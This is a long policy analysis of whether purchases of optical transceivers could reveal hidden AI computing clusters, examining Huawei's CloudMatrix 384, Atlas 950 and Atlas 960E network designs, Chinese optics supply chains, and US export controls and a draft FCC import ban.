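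Heavy use of optics makes smaller clusters noticeable to a verifier. If a monitoring system could only just detect the 400,000 modules in a cluster of 100,000 H100s, it could also detect a CloudMatrix cluster of about 17,000 H100e. That would cover much of the range in which Koopmanschap and Barten think hidden sites are possible. At the bottom of that range, 10,000 H100e of CloudMatrix systems would need about 237,000 modules, compared with 40,000 for H100s.

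An estimate of a cluster's size based only on the number of modules in a customs record could be off by a factor of two, since the 100,000-H100e cluster would need 2.4 million 400G modules but only 1.2 million 800G modules.

Transceiver purchases are also a poor guide to a country's computing power. If a country bought 500,000 400G modules for AI, those modules could connect about 125,000 H100e in ordinary Nvidia clusters or 21,000 H100e in CloudMatrix supernodes. To choose between these estimates, an observer would need to know which chips the country had and how it had connected them.

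## Whether weaker chips must mean more transceivers

The claim that restricted countries build optics-heavy clusters rests mostly on one Huawei design, CloudMatrix 384. Huawei has since announced two larger supernodes, the Atlas 950 and the Atlas 960E, under the same export controls. The Atlas 950 is a good test of the claim because its chip, the Ascend 950, is even weaker on paper than CloudMatrix 384's 910C. The Ascend 950 performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or about 0.5 H100e, compared with 0.76 for the 910C. If weaker chips forced a builder to use more optics, the Atlas 950 would need more transceivers per unit of computing power than CloudMatrix 384 does.

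### Short links for neighbours

According to Epoch AI, the Atlas 950 uses a Huawei design called UB-Mesh. *UB-Mesh* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Huawei engineers, starts from the data that chips exchange when they train a model. In its analysis of an in-house mixture-of-experts model, tensor parallelism produced 53% of the traffic, and sequence parallelism, which divides a long text among several chips, produced 44%. Data parallelism, which usually has to reach the most distant chips, produced little more than 1%.

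CloudMatrix 384's non-blocking network gives each chip the same speed to every node. With traffic like this, much of its long-distance capacity would sit idle. UB-Mesh puts most of each chip's links close by instead:

- Each board has eight chips, and every chip has a direct link to the other seven.
- Each rack has eight boards, and every chip also has a direct link to one chip on each of the other seven boards.
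- Sixteen racks form a four-by-four grid called a pod, with 1,024 chips. Each rack has direct links to the three others in its row and the three others in its column.
- Large switches join up to eight pods, for a total of 8,192 chips.

A chip therefore has direct links to 14 of the other 63 chips in its rack. It reaches the remaining 49 by sending data through a chip in between, since each Ascend can also act as a router.

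Most of these links are short enough for copper. Liao and colleagues estimate that 87% of the cables in such a network would be passive copper, about a metre long. Another 7% would be active copper cables, which boost the signal electronically and reach about ten metres. The remaining 6% would be fibre, whereas in CloudMatrix 384 every cable between nodes is fibre.

### How much bandwidth a distant chip gets

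The chip in the paper has 72 Unified Bus (UB) lanes. If it is the Ascend 950, which can send 1,000 gigabytes per second, each lane carries about 14 gigabytes per second. Liao and colleagues assign 16 of the 72 lanes to traffic between racks, so a rack of 64 chips has 1,024 outgoing lanes. Links to six other racks use 128 lanes each, or 768 in total, which leaves 256, only four per chip, for the switches that lead to other pods.

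| Destination of the data | Lanes per chip | Speed per chip when all chips send (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|
| All destinations together | 72 | 1,000 |
| Other racks | 16 | 220 |
| Other pods | 4 | 55 |

On CloudMatrix 384, a chip can send 392 gigabytes per second to other nodes even when all the other chips are sending. On a full-size Atlas 950 with these proportions, a chip would be able to send about a seventh of that to other pods, roughly the bandwidth DeepSeek's Nvidia chips had between ordinary servers. It could send faster when other chips are sending less, because the UB-Mesh software reroutes data over idle links.

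Epoch AI warns against comparing the Atlas 950's 1,000 gigabytes per second per chip with the 900 of Nvidia's 72-chip rack. Every chip in Nvidia's rack can communicate at that speed at the same time. Huawei's figure is the rate at which a chip can send data into a shared network, and the speed it gets depends on where the data is going. Huawei has not published the speeds between pairs of chips, or between the two halves of the machine, which are needed to compare the two systems.

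### What the mesh saves and what it costs

In the paper's design, only the links to other pods need fibre. They use the equivalent of four of each chip's 72 lanes. Four lanes fill one 400G module, so each chip needs two modules, one at its rack and one at the switch. If all 72 lanes ran over fibre to a single tier of switches, each chip would need 36. The design therefore needs 94% fewer modules, close to the 93% saving that Liao and colleagues report against a non-blocking network.

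Direct links reduced performance only slightly in simulations of training on 8,192 chips. Racks with direct links reached 93% to 96% of the speed of racks with a non-blocking network, and replacing the switches between racks with direct links reduced performance by less than 1%. More bandwidth between racks also helped little. Doubling it from 16 to 32 lanes per chip improved performance by only 1.85% on very long texts, and going from 8 to 16 lanes improved it by 0.44% on shorter ones.

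The mesh should also fail less often. Liao and colleagues estimate one network failure every 98.5 hours in an 8,192-chip system, compared with one every 13.8 hours in a non-blocking network. That estimate looks optimistic because it cuts yearly failures of optical links from 574 to 1.55. The mesh uses 93% fewer optical modules, which would still leave about 40 failures a year if each module were equally reliable. The interval between network failures would then be about 69 hours, still five times as long as in the non-blocking network.

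The performance results come from Huawei's own simulator, which its engineers checked against prototype hardware. The results cover only training, and the simulated mixture-of-experts models had 16 or 32 experts. DeepSeek-R1 has 256 per layer, and using such a model to answer users was the workload that gained most from CloudMatrix 384's uniform network. Liao and colleagues expect UB-Mesh to handle many experts well but report no test of this. Epoch AI thinks the design could perform competitively if Huawei's software keeps expert traffic local, but that a poor arrangement would repeatedly send data across the congested parts of the network.

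### The machine Huawei is selling

The product seems to use more fibre than the paper's design, which runs copper between nearby racks. In his 2025 keynote, Xu said that copper can connect at most two cabinets and that optical links would join all 160 cabinets of the Atlas 950. According to TecnoAndroid, DeepSeek's Ascend 950 systems also used optical links, although they had only 128 chips, few enough to fit in two cabinets.

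If all 16 lanes that leave the rack run over fibre, each chip in the Atlas 950 needs the equivalent of five to eight 400G modules. It needs five if the racks are linked directly, as in the paper, and eight if everything passes through switches in the 32 communications cabinets. Spare optical paths, which Huawei also advertises, could raise either figure. Without them, the Atlas 950 would use about half as much optical capacity per chip as CloudMatrix 384's scale-up network, which needs 14 modules per chip.

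The Atlas 950 is also smaller than planned so far. Huawei's roadmap listed 8,192 chips for the fourth quarter of 2026, and Techzine's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperPoD for AI infrastructure* repeats that number. But the machine Huawei showed in Shanghai in July 2026 connects 1,024, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】華為昇騰950超節點真機首亮相，可為萬億級參數大模型訓練提供算力支撐* (2026). That is exactly one UB-Mesh pod, with no other pods to connect to, so Huawei could in principle build its scale-up network without fibre.

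### The Atlas 960E: the same light in fewer parts

Huawei announced the Atlas 960E in September 2026. It joins up to 4,096 Ascend 960 chips, each about as fast as one H100 in 8-bit arithmetic. The system uses near-packaged optics (NPO), in which an optical engine on the circuit board does the work of a plug-in transceiver. The engine converts the signal to light a few centimetres from the AI chip's card, according to Xinhua's *中 화웨이, 차세대 AI 컴퓨팅 인프라 '성텅960슈퍼팟' 공개* (2026). Huawei's engine, Hi-ONE, has 36 channels of 200 gigabits per second, or 7.2 terabits per second in total, according to TechNode's *Huawei showcases a 7.2Tbps near-package optics module for AI infrastructure* (2026).

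In its launch announcement, Huawei (2026) states that about 5,500 of these engines replace the 48,000 plug-in 800G modules that the system would otherwise need. The optical capacity is almost the same either way:

- 5,500 engines × 7.2 terabits per second = 39,600 terabits per second
- 48,000 modules × 0.8 terabits per second = 38,400 terabits per second

Each engine does the work of nine 800G modules, so the number of parts falls by a factor of 8.7 while the capacity rises by 3%. (TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) gives 40,000 modules, but that would leave a gap of almost a quarter between the two capacities.)

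Huawei says the power saving is more than 550 kilowatts, about as much as a whole CloudMatrix 384 uses. The number is plausible. At the 16 to 17 watts that SemiAnalysis gives for an ordinary 800G module, 48,000 modules would draw about 790 kilowatts, and 550 is 70% of that. In a second press release, Huawei (2026) claims that the engine saves about 66%, mainly because it has no signal processor. But linear pluggable modules, the type that SemiAnalysis reports in CloudMatrix 384, also lack that processor. The same number of them would draw about 510 kilowatts, so the saving compared with them would be closer to 270 kilowatts.

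The new machine relies on optical links at least as much as the old one. If every fibre runs between a chip's cabinet and a switch, half of the optical capacity is at the switch end, and each chip can send about 600 gigabytes per second over fibre. That is a little over half of the 1,100 that Epoch AI lists for the Ascend 960. The rest would travel over copper inside the cabinet, which fits Huawei's description of the design as using copper for short links and optics for long ones.

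| Scale-up network | 400G equivalents per chip | 400G equivalents per H100e |
|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix 384 | 14 | 18 |
| Atlas 950, with copper between nearby racks | 2 | 4 |
| Atlas 950, with fibre between all cabinets | 5 to 8 | 10 to 16 |
| Atlas 960E | 24 | 24 |

By this measure the Atlas 960E is the most optical of Huawei's supernodes. But among those that certainly use fibre, it has the fewest optical parts per H100e, with 1.4 engines compared with CloudMatrix 384's 18 modules. A cluster can therefore carry much of its traffic by light without its owner buying many transceivers. An observer who counts modules would miss most of the optics in an Atlas 960E, because the engines are on the system's own boards. Technicians can still replace the engines individually after a failure, as ServerNews' *Huawei представила ИИ-систему Atlas 960E SuperPoD на базе UnifiedBus и NPO* explains, so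 an owner would need some spares.

The scale-out network between supernodes probably still uses plug-in modules. If Huawei gives each chip one 400G link through two tiers of switches, as in CloudMatrix 384, that network needs four modules per chip, or about 16,000 per supernode, three times the number of Hi-ONE engines. A cluster of 100,000 H100e would then have about 400,000 plug-in modules and 136,000 engines. Anyone counting plug-in modules would find about as many as in an H100 cluster, and far fewer than the 2.4 million in a CloudMatrix cluster.

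### What ships when

None of this changes what a buyer could get in 2026. *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达* (李, 2026) reports that an air-cooled version of the Ascend 960 supernode will go on sale in the second quarter of 2027 and a liquid-cooled one in the third. 聯合新聞網's *華為推新AI晶片叫陣輝達 昇騰960明年第1季提前亮相* (2026) puts each a quarter later. Huawei describes the Atlas 960E as fully liquid-cooled, so it should go on sale in the third quarter of 2027 by the first report, or the fourth by the second.

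The optical engine may also be less ready than the launch suggested. On 11 September, TechNode reported that, according to Huawei, the 7.2-terabit module was still in development and volume production depended on its suppliers. Six days later, Huawei called Hi-ONE the first mass-produced engine of its kind. Telecompaper's *Huawei debuts 3.2 Tbps and 7.2 Tbps near-packaged optical transceivers* describes a plan to install a slower 3.2-terabit generation first, later in 2026.

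Huawei said in September 2026 that it had already deployed more than 1,000 of its Ascend 910C supernodes, up from about 300 a year earlier. These systems use plug-in modules, and if they are all full-size, they contain almost seven million transceivers.

The Atlas 960E also differs from the Atlas 960 in Xu's 2025 roadmap, which was to arrive in the fourth quarter of 2027 with up to 15,488 chips in 220 cabinets. The new machine has about a quarter as many chips. 李 gives 4,096 as the maximum for the Ascend 960 supernode, which suggests that Huawei has replaced or at least postponed the larger plan. To go beyond 4,096 chips, Huawei would connect several supernodes over a scale-out network, up to 512,000 chips with two tiers of switches. Both the Atlas 950 and the Atlas 960 have shrunk between the roadmap and the product, and smaller supernodes need fewer long links.

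### Copper in China and optics in America

Other Chinese companies are also building supernodes from weaker chips. At the July 2026 conference in Shanghai, almost every major computing vendor showed one, according to China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026). 聯合新聞網's *華為昇騰950超節點首次真機亮相WAIC 384超節點已商用超750套* (2026) lists Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Inspur and others. The telecoms company ZTE built its system with the Chinese chip designers Biren, MetaX and Enflame. The publication notes that the vendors chose different technical routes.

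Many of these machines probably rely on copper. Huawei's rotating chairman, David Wang, said at the Atlas 960E launch that existing large computing systems mainly use copper cables, Xinhua reports. He was promoting an optical alternative, but his remark is consistent with Xu's two-cabinet limit for copper, which would allow up to 128 chips to be connected at 64 per cabinet. Published chip counts don't reveal the cabling, so the share of Chinese supernodes that use copper remains uncertain.

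Large clusters do not require large supernodes either. The cloud company JD Cloud and the chip designer Moore Threads plan a cluster of 100,000 Chinese GPUs, according to Global Times' *Huawei unveils Ascend 960 SuperPoD as AI computing demand grows* (2026). They could build it from copper-wired groups of any size and connect the groups over an ordinary scale-out network.

American companies are moving toward optical links between racks, although no export control stops them from buying the best chips. Nvidia's planned 576-chip system for 2028 uses them, and Epoch AI expects that the generation after it could extend to 1,152 chips in eight racks. Google already uses them in its pods of 9,216 chips. Each Google rack holds 64 chips in a four-by-four-by-four block, with each chip linked only to its nearest neighbours, so only the 96 links on the faces of the block leave the rack. That is 1.5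 per chip, compared with seven UB fibre links per chip in CloudMatrix 384.

Liao and colleagues decided against Google's kind of grid because it gives each pair of chips less bandwidth and handles the all-to-all traffic of expert parallelism less well. Still, Google's example shows that a group can be 24 times the size of CloudMatrix 384 with far fewer fibre links per chip.

### How much follows from the export controls

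Weaker chips push a builder towards optics because matching a given system takes more of them, the larger group fills more cabinets, and copper cannot reach across more than about two cabinets. But this only matters for work that needs a large, tightly connected group of chips, and even then the builder decides how much bandwidth to provide over the long links.

Suppose a restricted country put Ascend 950s in copper-wired racks of 64 and gave each chip an ordinary 400G link to the scale-out network. With two tiers of switches, the network would need four modules per chip. The chip is half as fast as an H100, so this is eight modules per H100e, twice as many as an H100 cluster needs. But a chip that calculates half as fast needs its data about half as fast, so the country could also halve the speed of the links, which would bring the optical intensity down to an H100 cluster's. In this example,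 weaker chips alone at most double the optical intensity, while CloudMatrix 384's is about six times an H100 cluster's.

The better argument for optics is that scarce chips are worth keeping busy, which can be roughly checked against prices. Architects' Tech Alliance puts the price of a 400G module below $200, so the 34 modules per chip that UB-Mesh saves would cost up to $6,800. In Liao and colleagues' simulations, the full network would make the chip at most 7% more productive in training. Buying the extra modules would make sense only if the chip were worth almost $100,000, about five times the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes for an Ascend 950DT. Including switches and electricity would raise that threshold.

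A government that could not buy more chips at any price might still value them that highly. Huawei was in a similar position in 2025, and it also had the cheap electricity that Patel and colleagues emphasise. A restricted country that was also short of power would have a good reason to use copper.

The timing also suggests that Huawei had a choice. In March 2025, UB-Mesh, a paper by Huawei engineers, described a network with 93% fewer optical modules. A month later, under the same export controls, the company presented CloudMatrix 384, which has 18 modules per chip. The controls help explain why Huawei wanted hundreds of weak chips to work as one machine, but they did not determine the number of transceivers.

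## Who can see the purchases when China makes its own optics

A government that imports transceivers leaves records with the seller and with customs officers on both sides of the border, but Huawei can make a transceiver in China and install it in a Chinese data centre without leaving any record outside the company. The argument's third premise, that outsiders can observe the purchases, therefore depends on who the outsiders are. Foreign customs authorities see only goods that cross a border. Suppliers abroad know their own customers, and investors can read what listed companies publish. Intelligence services may obtain documents that the others cannot.

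### Where the modules come from

Huawei makes its own optical modules, which it sells under the name StarryLink, and gets optical components from its chip subsidiary, HiSilicon. *CIOE24 Insights into China's Market* (2024), from the optics research firm Cignal AI, describes a "1+1" purchasing policy in which Huawei buys as much as it can from HiSilicon and a little from other companies to keep them going as a backup. This is a general description from 2024, so the mix of suppliers for CloudMatrix 384 may be different.

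Huawei sells CloudMatrix 384 as a complete system, so its customers probably don't order most of the optical modules separately. Atlas 960E customers have even less to order separately, because its Hi-ONE optical engines sit on the system's own circuit boards.

When Huawei launched CloudMatrix 384, Chinese stockbrokers tried to work out which listed companies would profit. Deng and Sun name two candidates: Huagong Technology, which reported clear demand for 800G modules without signal processors, and state-controlled Accelink, one of the few Chinese companies that made its own laser chips. The brokers they quote mention no orders from Huawei and were guessing from what each company could make.

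### The parts that still come from abroad

Chinese companies lead the world in finished modules but not in the parts inside them. Tom's Hardware's *FCC proposes import ban on Chinese optical transceivers* puts their share of the world's module-making capacity at about 56% in 2026. In 2025 they had only 16% of the capacity for two important types of laser, with almost 28% forecast for 2028. The electro-absorption modulated laser has a built-in shutter that encodes the data, while the continuous-wave laser shines steadily and a separate part does the encoding. Manufacturers build both on wafers of indium phosphide, and China controls some 70% of the indium market. Chinese companies therefore lead at both ends of the supply chain and Western companies lead in the middle, as Quinn also finds.

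CloudMatrix 384 may need few indium phosphide lasers. Its cabling plan specifies SR8 modules, which normally use VCSELs, cheaper lasers built on gallium arsenide. The shortage of indium phosphide lasers should therefore matter more for the FR4 modules that the plan recommends for longer distances.

The signal processor (DSP) is the other part that often comes from abroad. The American company Marvell is a leading supplier and still seeks Chinese customers. Marvell's *CIOE 2026* (2026) announces a talk by one of its DSP directors at the optics trade fair in Shenzhen in September 2026. If every module in 1,000 supernodes had a DSP, Huawei and its suppliers would have needed almost seven million of them, and a foreign chipmaker would probably notice an order that large.

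Patel and colleagues write that CloudMatrix 384 uses linear pluggable optics (LPO), which have no DSP. If they are right, there was no order for DSPs. An LPO module still needs a laser driver and an amplifier for the incoming signal, and a foreign maker of those parts might notice the demand.

| Link in the chain | Likely origin for CloudMatrix 384 | Who knows about the deal | What the deal reveals |
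|---|---|---|---|
| Modules that Huawei makes | Huawei's own factories | Huawei | Nothing to outsiders |
| Modules that Huawei buys | Chinese companies | The seller, and investors if the order is large | The size of an order, often without the buyer's name |
| Lasers | China or abroad | The seller, and customs if the lasers cross a border | How many lasers a module maker bought |
| DSPs, if the modules have them | Mostly American companies | The seller and customs | How many DSPs a module maker bought |
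| Raw materials for lasers | Mostly China | Chinese producers and authorities | Roughly how many lasers the industry can make for all uses |

A foreign supplier thus sees the module maker at most, and not the data centre where the modules end up.

### Seven million modules in a fast-growing market

Huawei announced in September 2026 that more than 1,000 supernodes had been deployed, TechNode reported. This is the company's own figure, not one based on a count of optical parts. 聯合新聞網 had put the number at more than 750 in July. At 6,912 optical modules each, 1,000 supernodes contain at most 6.9 million modules, and probably fewer, because some supernodes may have fewer than 384 chips or a smaller scale-out network.

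Manufacturers shipped almost 20 million modules of 400G or faster worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, according to Cignal AI's *Datacom Optical Component Revenue Doubles to $7.7 Billion in 1Q26* (2026). All the modules in Huawei's 1,000 supernodes would therefore equal about one month of world shipments. Quarterly shipments had grown by 145% in a year, an increase of nearly 12 million modules, which is more than the supernodes contain.

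Comparing yearly figures is fairer. Huawei's customers added about 700 supernodes in the year to September 2026, which took 4.8 million modules. At the first quarter's pace, the world would ship 80 million modules in a year, so Huawei's share would be about 6%. Its share of optical capacity would be lower, because most of the world's new modules run at 800G or faster.

Huawei's figure is easier to check against chip supply than against optics. A thousand supernodes need 384,000 Ascend 910C chips, a little over a third of the 1.05 million that Huawei could make from its TSMC dies, so the figure is plausible.

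Transceiver counts can still show that a claim is impossible. In April 2025, according to the English version of Deng and Sun's article, Huawei vice president Zhang Xiuzheng promised "tens of thousands" of supernodes in the first half of that year. Even 10,000 would need 69 million modules. Cignal AI's *Datacom Optical Component Revenue Surpasses $19B in 2025* (2026) gives a worldwide total of just over 42 million modules of 400G or faster for all of 2025. Zhang probably meant tens of thousands of chips, and the translator may have lost the distinction.

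### What each observer could learn

An analyst could in principle estimate China's domestic use by taking the number of modules Chinese companies make and subtracting exports, which appear in other countries' import records, but the error would be as large as the purchases it was meant to detect. If Chinese companies make 56% of 80 million modules a year, or 45 million, a 10% error is 4.5 million, nearly as many as Huawei's customers needed. The analyst would also have to separate out the modules that Chinese companies make outside China. A note from the research firm TrendForce, carried by I-Connect007, describes how AI demand is driving outsourcing to Southeast Asia.

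Regulators can inspect a product's components when its maker needs their permission to sell it. In November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) barred two products from the American market because they contained HiSilicon chips, according to Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026). A supernode installed in Inner Mongolia does not need FCC approval, so the agency cannot inspect its components this way.

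Suppliers abroad know more, especially when they cannot meet demand. Asianet Newsable's *LITE, COHR, AAOI, POET Rise Overnight* summarises an interview in which the chief executive of Lumentum, an American laser maker, said it had sold out of its optoelectronic products through early 2029. Lumentum expects a 30% shortfall on some products through 2028. A company with too few lasers must decide who gets them, so it has to know its customers. Cignal AI reported in November 2026 that Marvell was acquiring Lumentum, which would put DSPs and lasers under one American owner. The US government could then learn a lot about the foreign parts in Chinese modules from a single company.

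Such a supplier still might not know that Huawei was the final customer. The US licence requirement gives a buyer acting for Huawei a strong reason not to name it. In the Sophgo case, the evidence that TSMC's dies had reached Huawei came from taking the processors apart, not from TSMC's order records.

Chinese companies have to tell the stock exchange about very large orders, but they can leave out the customer's name, so investors may not know who is buying. Yuanjie, a maker of laser chips, announced on 13 November 2026 that "customer B" had ordered high-power lasers worth 1.744 billion yuan (about $260 million), according to 聯合新聞網's *美限制陸光通訊產業陰影下 陸光晶片巨頭年內四度擴產* (2026). That is more than Yuanjie's revenue for the first nine months of the year. The public learned the product, the price and the date, but not whether the lasers would end up in Chinese or American data centres. Yuanjie itself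 knows more about future purchases, and told investors that its customers' demand was clear for the next two years.

The largest Chinese module maker, Zhongji Innolight, is too big for Huawei's orders to show up in its results. DIGITIMES's *Zhongji InnoLight revenue and profit more than double in 3Q26* (2026) puts its third-quarter revenue at $4.17 billion and attributes the growth to AI construction worldwide. At $200 per module, the upper limit given by Architects' Tech Alliance, 4.8 million modules would cost under $1 billion. Even if Huawei had bought them all from Innolight, that would be about 6% of Innolight's yearly revenue at the current pace. At a company with sales of $1.2 billion a year, the same order would be most of the business, and investors would notice. A buyer that wanted to hide its purchases could therefore order from the largest company.

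Innolight's accounts, at least, have become easier to read since it listed its shares in Hong Kong in 2026. LEDinside's *ZJ Innolight Debuts on HKEX in Record IPO* (2026) names Blackstone, Temasek and Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund among the main investors. The company plans to add capacity for about 50 million modules a year over the next three years, seven times as many as all of Huawei's 1,000 supernodes contain. Foreign shareholders will therefore get good information about Innolight, but its growth comes mainly from the big cloud companies.

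Intelligence services are the only observers who might see transfers inside Huawei. An agency with access to Huawei's delivery records could count modules, but the same records would probably list the Ascend chips, which are a more direct measure of computing power. Module counts would be most useful to an agency that had a source at an optics supplier but none at Huawei. An agency could also take apart a captured or purchased module to find out who made the laser and amplifier, then ask those companies about their customers.

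### Would anyone recognise a supernode's modules?

The fourth premise is that outsiders can tell purchases for AI apart from other purchases. CloudMatrix 384 makes this easier because its scale-up network uses thousands of short links, all of the same type, whereas a telephone company needs modules that reach kilometres. A large order for SR8 modules, which reach only about 100 metres, must be for use inside a building.

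If Huawei's modules lack digital signal processors (DSPs), as linear pluggable optics (LPO) do, its purchases would be even easier to identify. GoPhotonics' *CIOE 2026 to Spotlight AI-Driven Optical Communication and Semiconductor Technologies* describes LPO as ideal for short links inside racks, but Huawei put thousands of its modules between racks. Their 400G speed is also becoming unusual, since more than half of the high-speed modules that manufacturers ship now run at 800G. Someone with the full sales list would therefore notice millions of new 400G short-reach modules without DSPs. But ordinary data centres also use short 400G links, and it is not certain that Huawei's modules lack DSPs.

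The best clue is the ratio of modules to chips. CloudMatrix 384 uses 18 modules per chip, 14 of them for the scale-up network, while an ordinary cluster uses about four. If Huawei used seven million modules, they could connect 384,000 chips in supernodes or more than 1.7 million in ordinary clusters. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025, so an analyst who knew the module count would suspect that many of the modules were in supernodes. But the analyst would need figures for both Huawei's modules and its chips, which are the hardest numbers to get.

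Purchases of optical modules will also become a weaker clue as Huawei changes its designs. The Atlas 950 needs about half as much optical capacity per chip as the CloudMatrix 384, and the Atlas 960E replaces the scale-up modules with optical engines. Anyone looking for 14 short-reach modules per chip would miss both.

### The American draft ban

US policy could change how much outsiders can learn from the Chinese market. On 4 August 2026, Reuters reported that the FCC was drafting a ban on imports of new models of Chinese optical transceivers. Officials feared that China could use them to steal data, install malware or disrupt data centres. Quinn considers only the last plausible. A transceiver turns bits into light without reading them, and cloud companies encrypt their traffic before it reaches the transceiver. *The US wants Chinese optics out of its AI data centres* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports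 that Innolight's shares fell by as much as 16% the day after the Reuters report. Innolight replied that the FCC had issued no such document, according to TechNode's *Chinese optical-module makers respond to reported US restrictions on imports* (2026).

The FCC would probably use its Covered List, a register of equipment that the US government considers a security risk. Most electronic devices need FCC authorisation before anyone can import them, and equipment on the list cannot get it. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) explains that models already authorised remain legal, but new models and variants need their own authorisation. The FCC has used the list this way for drones, routers, power inverters and robots. It covered all foreign-made products in those categories, but companies that promised to move production to the United States could apply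 for an exemption.

A separate rule already affects Huawei. Since 13 October 2026, the FCC has refused to authorise products that contain logic chips from companies on the list, and it used this rule against the two products with HiSilicon chips. The large Chinese transceiver makers are not on the list, so their modules remain legal unless they contain logic chips from companies that are.

The draft ban's effect on the market depends mostly on two unclear points, what counts as a "new" module and whether the ban would apply to Chinese companies or to factories in China. Cignal AI's *FCC Ban on New Chinese Optical Modules* (2026) notes that "new" could include cheaper revisions of existing 800G and 1.6T modules. If the ban applied only to factories in China, Chinese companies could keep selling to American customers from plants elsewhere.

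American cloud companies have fought the plan. The Information Technology Industry Council, which represents some of them, asked the FCC in August to leave transceivers off the list. Amazon, Google, Meta, CoreWeave, Cisco and Microsoft took part in a White House meeting, and executives told officials that they might need up to ten years to comply. A Reuters story published in French by Boursorama, *Les mesures restrictives de Trump concernant les centres de données en Chine*, reports that the plan is going ahead anyway, although the administration could still drop it. Officials had hoped the rule would take effect by the end of 2026. Steptoe's *FCC Moves Full Speed Ahead On Covered List* (25 November 2026) does not include transceivers among the listed products, and 聯合新聞網 reported around the start of December that the government had not yet formally adopted the ban.

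### Would a split market be easier to read?

If the ban split the market, with American data centres buying from American and allied suppliers and Chinese companies selling mainly at home, Chinese demand would be easier to see in company reports. A Chinese module maker that earns 90% of its revenue abroad can double its domestic sales and grow by only 10%, which investors could easily attribute to American orders. If it had no exports, doubling its domestic sales would double its revenue.

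Chinese demand might also differ from American demand. Cignal AI notes that the Chinese market has "unique requirements" that influence its choice of technology. If Chinese clusters kept using more 400G modules and LPO than American ones, for example, a supplier's product mix would give some indication of where its modules went.

But the clean split is unlikely. The draft covers only new models, and I-Connect007 reports that TrendForce expects a transition in which already authorised modules could stay on sale. Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research, which puts the Chinese share of world supply at nearly two thirds, argues that the market can't be divided neatly by geography because it combines Western chips with Chinese manufacturing. Innolight could also keep exporting to Europe, the Middle East and the rest of Asia, and those sales would again hide the domestic ones.

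A split would also take away foreigners' best view of the purchases. Chinese module makers that lost access to American customers would have a stronger reason to replace American parts, and Western suppliers would then know less about their orders. This change is already under way without a ban. 聯合新聞網 lists four expansions by Yuanjie in 2026, which together add about 7 billion yuan ($1 billion) of planned investment. American companies have warned the White House that China could retaliate by stopping exports of indium phosphide.

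A split market would probably make China's total demand for optics easier to estimate but individual buyers harder to identify. That would help investors measure how much Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and others were building in total. A verifier looking for one undeclared cluster needs to identify the buyer, though, and fewer foreign companies would be in a position to notice an unusual order.

### The best case for visibility

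Researchers looking for Chinese clusters through optics would combine these sources. A teardown of one module would show which companies made its parts. American suppliers could report, voluntarily or under a legal order, which module makers had suddenly bought more drivers, lasers or DSPs. Filings by listed companies would add the size and date of large orders, and Chinese firms have some incentive to advertise a boom because they compete for investors' attention. The modules' speed and short reach would narrow down their use. Researchers could then compare the result with estimates of Huawei's chip output and with the company's announcements.

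This could work reasonably well for the country as a whole. For instance, it might show that Huawei was building far more supernodes than it admitted. Building twice the announced number would require another seven million modules, and some of Huawei's suppliers would probably let that slip in their results or in conversations with analysts.

Tracking purchases of optics would work much less well for a hidden cluster. A CloudMatrix site with 10,000 H100e, at the bottom of the range that Koopmanschap and Barten think a government could hide, needs about 237,000 optical modules. That is 5% of what Huawei's customers used in a year and 0.3% of world shipments at the current pace. Huawei could take them from its own factories, or a supplier could add them to an existing order, without outsiders noticing.

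A site with 100,000 H100e would need 2.4 million modules, half of what Huawei's customers used in a year, and 131,000 chips, also half of the year's total. People in the supply chain would certainly know about purchases that large. Each supernode contains fixed numbers of modules and chips, so someone inside Huawei would learn nothing more from counting modules than from counting chips. Outsiders could get independent evidence from module purchases only to the extent that Huawei buys from companies they can watch, and its purchasing policy keeps that share small.

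## Restricted countries that would have to import the system

A country with no optics industry has to import every transceiver, so at least one foreign seller and two customs services handle the goods. Watching optics imports should therefore work best for detecting AI clusters in countries such as Russia and Iran, and in others that cannot get Nvidia chips.

That last group may grow. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the US began on 19 November 2026 to require licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States. The government said the chips might otherwise be passed on to China. Buyers who cannot get a licence might turn to Huawei.

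### What Huawei has offered abroad

In July 2025 Huawei was offering a few thousand of its older Ascend 910B chips to buyers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, according to a Bloomberg report republished by Advisor Perspectives (2025). Huawei had too few of the better 910C chips to export any. Foreign customers could instead get remote access to CloudMatrix 384 systems in China. None of these offers had led to a deal.

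In May 2025 Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced that the country would deploy 3,000 units of Huawei's main AI product by 2026. Teo's office withdrew the remarks the next day, and the trade ministry said the government had neither developed nor endorsed the project, as The Star's *Malaysian govt not involved in Skyvast-Huawei AI initiatives, Miti clarifies* (2025) reports. Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia. Teo had also said that the first part of the system ran on eight Ascend chips, which would be a single server, according to Developing Telecoms' *Malaysia ministry backtracks on use of Huawei GPUs in sovereign AI stack*.

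The US Commerce Department had just warned companies that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" could violate American export controls, because Huawei relies on American technology to make them. It dropped the worldwide wording after China objected. Advisor Perspectives notes that the department still warned of penalties for unapproved use of the 910B, the 910C and a planned 910D. That threat matters in Malaysia, which also wants American chips. Russia and Iran have less to lose because they have little chance of buying American chips legally.

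Huawei's offers became more ambitious in 2026. It launched the Atlas 950 for overseas customers in March, and by August it had bid to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government. Stan (2026), in *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters*, describes a plan for 1,408 Ascend 950 chips to train models and 600 more chips, either 950s or 910Bs, to run them. 최, in *中화웨이, 이집트에 최첨단 AI 칩 2천개 공급 제안*, reports that the data centres were for military and surveillance use. The US State Department responded by trying to organise a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft.

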